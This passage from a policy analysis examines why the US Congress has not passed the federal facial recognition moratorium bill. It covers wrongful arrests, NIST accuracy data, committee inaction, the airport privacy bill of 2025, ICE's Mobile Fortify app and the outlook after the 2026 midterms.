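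All four versions of the bill are broader than the ACLU's 2019 request, in which Guliani asked for a halt to law enforcement and immigration use of face recognition. The bill would cover every federal body, including those that use face recognition only to prevent benefit fraud or control access to a website. It would also cover recognition by voice or gait and the inference of emotions. It was unclear whether Guliani's request included local police. The bill would put financial pressure on them without directly prohibiting their searches.

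### Wrongful arrests

The ACLU (2021) endorsed the second version of the bill the day it was introduced. Kate Ruane, the ACLU's senior legislative counsel, said the dangers of face recognition were "not hypothetical". She blamed the technology's inaccuracy for the wrongful arrests of several black men, including Robert Williams. Her statement also appears in ACLU of Massachusetts' *ACLU Comment on Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act*.

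Detroit police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The Michigan State Police had run a blurry still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photo of him. Detectives put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person. She picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

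News of Williams's arrest broke the day before the first bill appeared, and Axios' *Bill would ban police use of face recognition* (2020) connected the two. Microsoft had just said it would not sell face recognition to police until a national law was in place, Amazon had paused its sales to police for a year, and IBM had left the business. In July 2021, Williams described his arrest to a House Judiciary subcommittee.

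His case is good evidence that a false match can put an innocent person in jail. It also undermines the assurance Congress heard in 2012 that a human would check the results. In his case, the human check was a line-up based on the software's false match, shown to someone who had no independent memory of the thief.

But Williams's case is weaker evidence for this particular bill, because the agencies responsible belonged to a city and a state, which the bill would reach only through the grant condition. Detroit also settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 by paying $300,000 and promising that officers would not arrest anyone based on a face match alone. Critics of a moratorium could cite that promise as a way to address the problem without a ban. However, the promise works only if police follow it, and other cities have no such obligation.

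The ACLU filed two more wrongful-arrest suits in 2026, in Maryland in April and in Florida in June. Mills traces both arrests to incorrect matches. Because the suits are recent, they count against the suggestion that only older software makes such errors. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and the courts have not yet tested the claims in either case.

An ACLU article from April 2026, listed in Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests. Ban the Scan also counts at least 22,000 searches by New York's police alone between 2016 and 2019. Dividing the arrests by the searches would not give a meaningful error rate, because police often do not tell suspects about a search, so the known cases are a minimum, and many searches lead to no arrest.

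### Accuracy and the NIST results

In 2026 the sponsors said face recognition could misidentify Asian, black and brown people up to 100 times as often as white men. Mills identifies the evidence as a December 2019 NIST study, which found that false match rates in one-to-one comparisons were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

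NIST had tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photos, including mugshots, visa photos and pictures from border crossings. The hundredfold figure was the top of the range for one-to-one verification, so it does not apply to a typical police search. In one-to-many searches of mugshots, NIST found higher false match rates for black women, but some algorithms did not show large differences between groups, and these were also among the most accurate.

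A ratio also doesn't show how often errors happen. Suppose the software falsely matches one pair in ten million for one group and one pair in a million for another. By the formula for the Rekognition test, a search of a million photos of people from the same group would produce at least one false match about 10 percent of the time for the first group and 63 percent for the second. If the software were a thousand times more accurate, the second group would still face ten times the first group's risk, but its risk would be less than one in a thousand per search.

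The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes restrictions on new technology, argued in 2020 that NIST's data showed the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist, and that critics were judging the whole industry by its weaker products. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that face recognition is inherently inaccurate for some groups, but it is less useful as a defence of police practice, because no federal law requires departments to buy the best algorithms.

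Accuracy has continued to improve. In NIST's 2025 tests, the leading algorithms missed the right person in about one in a thousand searches of a database of 12 million people. Those tests used good photos, whereas the still that led to Williams's arrest was dark and blurred. No algorithm, however accurate, can find a person who is not in the database. If the software always returns a full list of candidates, as the FBI's did, everyone on the list will then be the wrong person.

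Guliani's argument about unequal policing would still apply even if the software were better. *Recognizing the Threats* (2021), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, also makes this argument in support of a moratorium.

### Investigations and everyday uses

Security Sales & Integration's *Federal Ban on Facial Recognition Reintroduced; SIA Opposes, Speaks Out* (2021) reported that the Security Industry Association (SIA), whose members sell security equipment, opposed the 2021 bill. SIA wanted Congress to require safeguards and human supervision instead. SIA and ITIF argue that a moratorium would take a useful tool away from investigators.

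Defenders of the technology often cite the 2018 shooting at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland. After his arrest, the gunman refused to give his name, and police identified him by searching a state photo database. The search saved time but played no part in catching him. Searches for trafficked children are a stronger example, because investigators may have nothing except a photo from an online advertisement. The bill would bar federal agents from running such searches.

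Supporters of the moratorium reply that anecdotes don't show how often face recognition helps. Mills notes that critics see no clear evidence that it reduces crime enough to justify its use. The FBI didn't count the arrests that followed its searches, which made the effect on crime harder to assess. Still, a tool can solve some serious cases without measurably lowering the crime rate. The lack of records is a good reason to require agencies to keep them, but a weaker reason to stop every search in the meantime.

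The industry's complaint about breadth has more support in the bill's text. The trade magazine SDM's *Facial Recognition & Biometric Technology Moratorium Act Reintroduced in Congress* (2021) describes a "blanket ban" on nearly all biometric and related image analytics. This is close to accurate for federal agencies, but it overstates the effect on local police, who could keep using the technology if they gave up the grant, and ignores the exemption for fingerprints. The sponsors can answer that Congress could authorise harmless uses at any time, even in the same bill. But none of the published texts authorises identity checks, although those checks involve neither the mugshot searches nor the tracking across cameras that Guliani had warned about.

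## Why Congress has passed no federal law

Most bills die in committee, so the moratorium bill's failure is not unusual. It is more surprising that Congress had passed neither a moratorium nor general rules on face recognition by December 2026, since members of both parties had called for a law in May 2019. The official record shows where the bills stopped but rarely why, so most explanations are inferred from the timing of events and who sponsored each bill. The best-documented case is an airport bill that a Senate committee dropped from its agenda in 2025, two days after industry groups asked for a delay.

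### The committee record

The first three versions of the moratorium bill expired without getting past referral to committee.

| Introduced | House committees | House sponsors | Senate committee | Senate sponsors | Action after referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Judiciary, Oversight | 18 Democrats | Judiciary | 5 | None recorded |
| June 2021 | Judiciary, Oversight | 17 Democrats | Judiciary | 5 Democrats, 1 independent | None recorded |
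| March 2023 | Judiciary, Oversight | 15 Democrats | Judiciary | 5 Democrats, 1 independent | None recorded |

These counts include each bill's lead sponsor. ProPublica lists no action after referral for the first two House bills, and LegiScan, another bill tracker, lists none for the 2023 bills. BillTrack50's *S4084* (2020) marks the first Senate bill as dead at the end of 2020, and Nextgov's *Lawmakers Renew Effort to Ban Federal Agencies from Using Facial Recognition Tech* (2021) confirms that neither 2020 bill left committee. None of these records shows a hearing, markup or vote on the bills themselves.

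At least nine House Democrats and four Senate Democrats backed the September 2026 version when it was introduced. Its provisions match those of the earlier versions, so it probably falls under the same committees. On 5 December, it had less than a month left before it expired.

Even at its peak in 2020, the House bill had 18 sponsors among 435 members, and fewer than one in ten House Democrats sponsored it. The number of sponsors is an imperfect measure of support, because members may not bother to sponsor a bill they expect to fail. But the number did not grow over the next two versions, even though the wrongful arrests became widely known in those years.

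Democrats held both chambers and the presidency in 2021 and 2022, so Republican opposition cannot fully explain why the bill failed to advance. Democrats chaired every committee that had the bill, but none of those committees marked it up. A House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on police use of face recognition in July 2021, and CDT reported that members of both parties appeared to agree that the technology seriously threatened civil liberties. The hearing examined the technology in general, and the committee took no recorded action on the bill afterwards. Judging by this inaction, Democratic leaders probably did not think a full halt was worth the votes they might lose.

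### The bill promised in January 2020

Cummings died in October 2019, and Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, succeeded him as chair of the Oversight Committee. She opened its third hearing on face recognition on 15 January 2020. She promised that the committee would introduce and mark up "common sense" legislation "in the very near future" (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, 2020). Jordan said Republicans also had a bill in mind and that he was working on it with Democrats.

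The bill Jordan described was much weaker than a moratorium. It would have provided "transparency and accountability" about the federal government's purchase and use of the software, because Congress did not even know how and when agencies used it. He said he did not intend to hamper private companies unnecessarily, and he worried that local bans were creating a patchwork of laws that might impede legitimate uses. When Jordan called for a "time out" in 2019, he may have meant something well short of what the ACLU requested.

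The members also disagreed about what the problem was. Maloney stressed errors and said the technology was "not ready for primetime". Gomez said he had not been paying attention to the issue until the ACLU's test misidentified him. Meadows thought it was a mistake to focus on errors, because he expected false matches to disappear "within months". He was more afraid that the software would identify Gomez correctly and that officials would misuse the result.

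Meadows was far too optimistic about accuracy, as the later wrongful arrests showed. But he was right that the case for a law based on errors weakens as the software improves. His own concern was closer to Guliani's argument about tracking people at protests, and it could have supported strict limits on use. Under Jordan's bill, as he described it, Congress would mainly have learned what agencies were doing.

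No markup followed. On the day of the hearing, the House sent its articles of impeachment against President Trump to the Senate. Within weeks, Jordan had moved to the Judiciary Committee as its senior Republican. By the time Meadows left Congress at the end of March to become Trump's chief of staff, the pandemic had disrupted nearly all committee work. Cummings's death and these events plausibly ended the effort, since it depended on a few people who had built some trust. The only evidence for this is the order of events.

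Those events also don't explain why Congress has passed no law since 2020. Jordan has chaired the House Judiciary Committee since January 2023, so he could have scheduled a hearing on the 2023 moratorium bill or introduced his own transparency bill instead. The record shows no action on the moratorium bill under his chairmanship. His concern about government surveillance in 2019 may have been sincere, but it did not lead him to advance a moratorium once he had the power.

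### A halt or rules for use

Members who wanted limits proposed several designs, and they differed in whom they would restrict:

- **Companies.** In March 2019 Senators Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, proposed that companies must get people's consent before using face recognition to identify or track them. The bill did not deal with police or immigration agencies, which were the subject of the ACLU's request.
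- **Federal agents who track people.** In November 2019 Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, proposed a warrant requirement for following someone with face recognition for more than 72 hours. A single search of a photo database, the FBI's usual practice, would not have needed a warrant.
- **Police in general.** The Facial Recognition Act, from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would allow police use under rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 version, H.R. 4695, would require annual accuracy and bias testing by NIST.
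- **Immigration officers.** The ICE Out of Our Faces Act of February 2026 would ban ICE and CBP from acquiring or using the technology. According to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), it would also make the agencies delete the data they had collected for such systems, and let individuals and state attorneys general seek civil penalties.

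None of these bills would fully meet the requests in the ACLU's 2019 testimony. Guliani told the House that warrants alone were not enough, and the Coons-Lee bill would have required them only for prolonged tracking. Lieu's testing rule addresses her complaint about unequal errors but not the one about unequal policing. The immigration bill comes closest, but it would deliver only half of what she asked for because it leaves out the FBI and police.

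The sponsor lists offer only limited evidence that limits on face recognition failed because their supporters were split between a halt and rules. Markey and Merkley led the moratorium bill and the immigration ban, and both also sponsored a bill that would let airports keep using face recognition under rules. They evidently saw no contradiction in asking for a halt while accepting something less.

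Bills to regulate face recognition have fared no better than bills to halt it. LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Act of 2023* (2023) shows that an earlier version of Lieu's bill had six sponsors, all Democrats, and that its last listed action was referral to committee. Republicans have been more willing to sponsor bills with a narrow target, such as companies, long-term tracking or airports. In April 2026 Lee was again working on a warrant requirement, this time with Wyden, a sponsor of the moratorium bill. Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches* describes their proposal and a second, narrower one as part of a bipartisan push.

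The Congressional Research Service suggests another obstacle to legislation. There is no agreed definition of "facial recognition", which "may impede" clear legislation. Two bills from the current Congress define the term differently. One, on public housing, covers software that infers emotions or associations from a person's face, head or body, as the moratorium bill does. The other, H.R. 3782, covers only systems that identify and verify a person from an image. The TSA calls its own one-to-one checks "facial comparison".

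Definitions are hard to draft, but that is a weak explanation for why the moratorium bill stalled, since members settle definitions in markups and the bill never had one. Definitions probably matter more because a broad one draws opposition from airports, airlines and phone makers, who might have ignored a bill about police searches.

### The airport bill of 2025

The 2023 version of the Traveler Privacy Protection Act would have banned the TSA from using face recognition unless Congress explicitly authorised it. It was much like the moratorium bill but covered only one agency. In 2024 Merkley and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to attach similar limits to a large aviation bill, but airports, airlines and the TSA successfully opposed the limits. On 8 May 2025 the two senators introduced a milder version of the act, S. 1691. By July it had three Democratic and three Republican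 sponsors.

The new bill would let the TSA continue to verify passengers' identities by face. According to The Lobby's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025), the main conditions in the bill as introduced are that the agency notify passengers before each scan, get their express consent and offer another way to prove their identity.

The ACLU supported the bill. *Vote Yes* (2025), a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee that three other groups also signed, said the bill would "largely codify and improve upon" what the TSA already did. The TSA's promises to delete data and keep scans optional rested only on its own policy, so a later administration could drop them. The letter quoted David Pekoske, who said in 2023, when he was head of the TSA, that the agency would eventually "require biometrics across the board". The letter is also the clearest evidence that the ACLU will accept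 rules for some uses while still endorsing a moratorium on all federal use.

The committee planned to mark up the bill on 30 July. Two days earlier, the American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE), two other airport and airline associations and the U.S. Travel Association asked the committee's leaders to delay the markup. AAAE's *Urge Your Senators to Oppose Legislation Limiting Facial Recognition Technology at Checkpoints* (2025) told airports to make the same request to their senators and supplied talking points. It argued that the machines detected fraudulent documents better than manual checks did, and that the bill would obstruct new systems needed for the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics.

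The committee removed the bill from its agenda on the morning of the markup. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said some members had questions and that work would continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Airport Face-Scan Opt-Out Stalls After Travel Industry Pushback* (2025). The American Association of Airport Executives told its members "We were successful today" in *Facial Recognition Bill Pulled from Senate Commerce Business Meeting* (2025), though it expected the bill to return. The bill was still in the committee in September 2026.

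The request, the cancellation and the claim of credit are documented, but it is less certain that the request caused the cancellation. A trade association has a reason to exaggerate its influence to its paying members. Deseret News' *Congress cracks down on TSA facial recognition* (2025) called the reasons for the cancellation "not entirely clear" and cited a Politico report that the TSA itself had lobbied. Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up as privacy bill derailed* reported similar allegations from several anonymous Republican sources. Still, Cruz's explanation is compatible with successful lobbying, since the associations had set out to raise questions among members of Congress. Lobbying by the industry, the agency or both very likely caused the delay.

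The two sides also disagreed about what the bill would do. The industry letter called it a "blanket ban", which was wrong, since identity checks could continue. The ACLU replied that the bill did not regulate airlines, which was true of the text but probably understated the effect on them. Papers, Please!, a group that opposes identity checks on travellers, wrote in *Senate postpones hearing on TSA facial recognition and ID verification* (2025) that the bill would stop the TSA from providing face recognition to airlines and airports for steps such as bag drops and boarding.

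Papers, Please! nevertheless thought the bill would do more harm than good, because it would add a new identity verification mandate to federal law. Here supporters of limits did disagree about whether to halt face recognition or regulate it. But nothing suggests that this objection influenced the committee, which had heard from much larger organisations on the other side.

This case is only indirect evidence about the moratorium bill, which never got close enough to a markup for opponents to need to block it. But a bill with three Republican sponsors and an exemption for identity checks could not get a committee vote, so a ban on all federal use would presumably meet stronger resistance from the same groups, and from police and border agencies as well.

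### Mobile Fortify and the rising cost of a halt

When Guliani testified in 2019, the TSA was still running pilots. By July 2025, according to AAAE, 263 airports had a total of 2,162 TSA machines that compared travellers' faces with their identity documents. In December 2025 a new rule expanded CBP's use of face recognition to all noncitizens entering or leaving the country. An immediate halt would now interrupt routine operations across the country, rather than the pilots it would have interrupted in 2019.

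The agencies could manage without face recognition, though less easily. TSA officers already check documents by eye for passengers who decline a scan. CBP could use fingerprints, which the moratorium bill exempts, but it would need more equipment and time. The companies that sell these systems also have more business to protect. *Biometrics industry urges Congress to expand border screening* (Kimery, 2026) reported that the companies' trade association asked Congress in October 2026 to expand biometric screening at land borders, with some limits on profiling travellers. All this probably makes members more reluctant to vote for a halt, though no member has to give that as a reason when a bill never reaches a vote.

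Mobile Fortify has had a different political effect. ICE officers use this phone app to photograph a person's face and send the image to a CBP system that searches for a match. The Congressional Research Service reports that ICE does not have to let people decline, scans citizens as well as noncitizens, and keeps each photo for 15 years. A class action filed in Minnesota in January 2026 claims that officers detained a US citizen after repeatedly trying to scan his face.

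Officers in the street can now use the app to try to identify a stranger within moments, which Guliani mostly described as a future danger. In a video that senators cited in November 2025, an officer asks a colleague "can you do a facial?" after a young man says he has no identification. In September, Senator Edward Markey had asked ICE to stop using the app and requested answers by 2 October. The agency had not replied a month later, according to his office's *Senator Markey requested answers in September, ICE has not responded*.

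Democrats responded with several bills. One in January 2026 would restrict the app, and the ICE Out of Our Faces Act followed in February. LegiScan's *US HB9314* (2026) lists nine sponsors, all Democrats, for a June bill to suspend certain Homeland Security surveillance contracts. The moratorium bill returned in September.

The growing use of face recognition has strengthened the case for a halt but also made one more disruptive. It has probably made Republican support harder to win, too. In 2019 Jordan could imagine a biased FBI agent using the technology against conservatives, but in 2026 the best-known federal use serves a Republican president's immigration policy, and a vote to stop it looks like a vote against that policy. The sponsor lists fit this explanation, since Republicans joined the airport bill but not the moratorium or the February bill to ban use by ICE and CBP.

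### Licence plate readers and the midterms

Cross-party concern about surveillance has continued, but in 2026 much of it was about tracking cars. On 23 September, two days before the moratorium bill returned, the ACLU's Chad Marlow testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The hearing was about Flock Safety, a company whose cameras read licence plates for local police. Marlow (2026) said in *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* that Flock collected more than 20 billion scans a month, about 57 for every person in the country.

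Marlow argued that artificial intelligence had made it easy to find patterns in such a mass of records. His example was a driver who parks near the same church every Tuesday evening, when Alcoholics Anonymous meets there. Software could infer that the driver is an alcoholic, and someone who knew it could do so might stop going to meetings. Guliani had made essentially the same argument about face recognition cameras.

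By November, members of both parties were backing at least nine bills on plate readers, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026). A federal judge had ruled in October that the technology was a dragnet surveillance system. The parent committee of Hawley's subcommittee received the first three Senate versions of the moratorium bill, so indifference to surveillance probably doesn't explain why it failed to act on them. Its members may find it easier to restrict a private company's cameras than to take a tool away from federal agents.

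Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. The moratorium bill's sponsors will then have to introduce it again. Democrats will choose the chairs of the committees that handle it, so Jordan will no longer control whether the House Judiciary Committee takes it up. A hearing or a markup will be more likely, but neither is guaranteed, as the record of 2021 and 2022 shows.

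Passing the bill would be much harder. It would almost certainly need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and no version has had a Republican sponsor in the House. It would then need the signature of a president whose immigration officers use face recognition every day.

Democrats could make more progress on limiting face recognition through a spending bill. In February 2026 they threatened to block funding for the Department of Homeland Security unless it accepted "dramatic changes" to immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Democrats seek to bar ICE, CBP from using facial recognition tech*. A clause barring ICE from spending money on Mobile Fortify would be far narrower than the moratorium and might last only a year, but Trump could not veto it without vetoing the whole spending bill.

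The new majority can also investigate without passing a law or getting the president's agreement. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on artificial intelligence (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Committees could use them to find out how often ICE scans people, how many matches are wrong and whether prosecutors tell defendants about searches. Guliani asked for much of that information in 2019.
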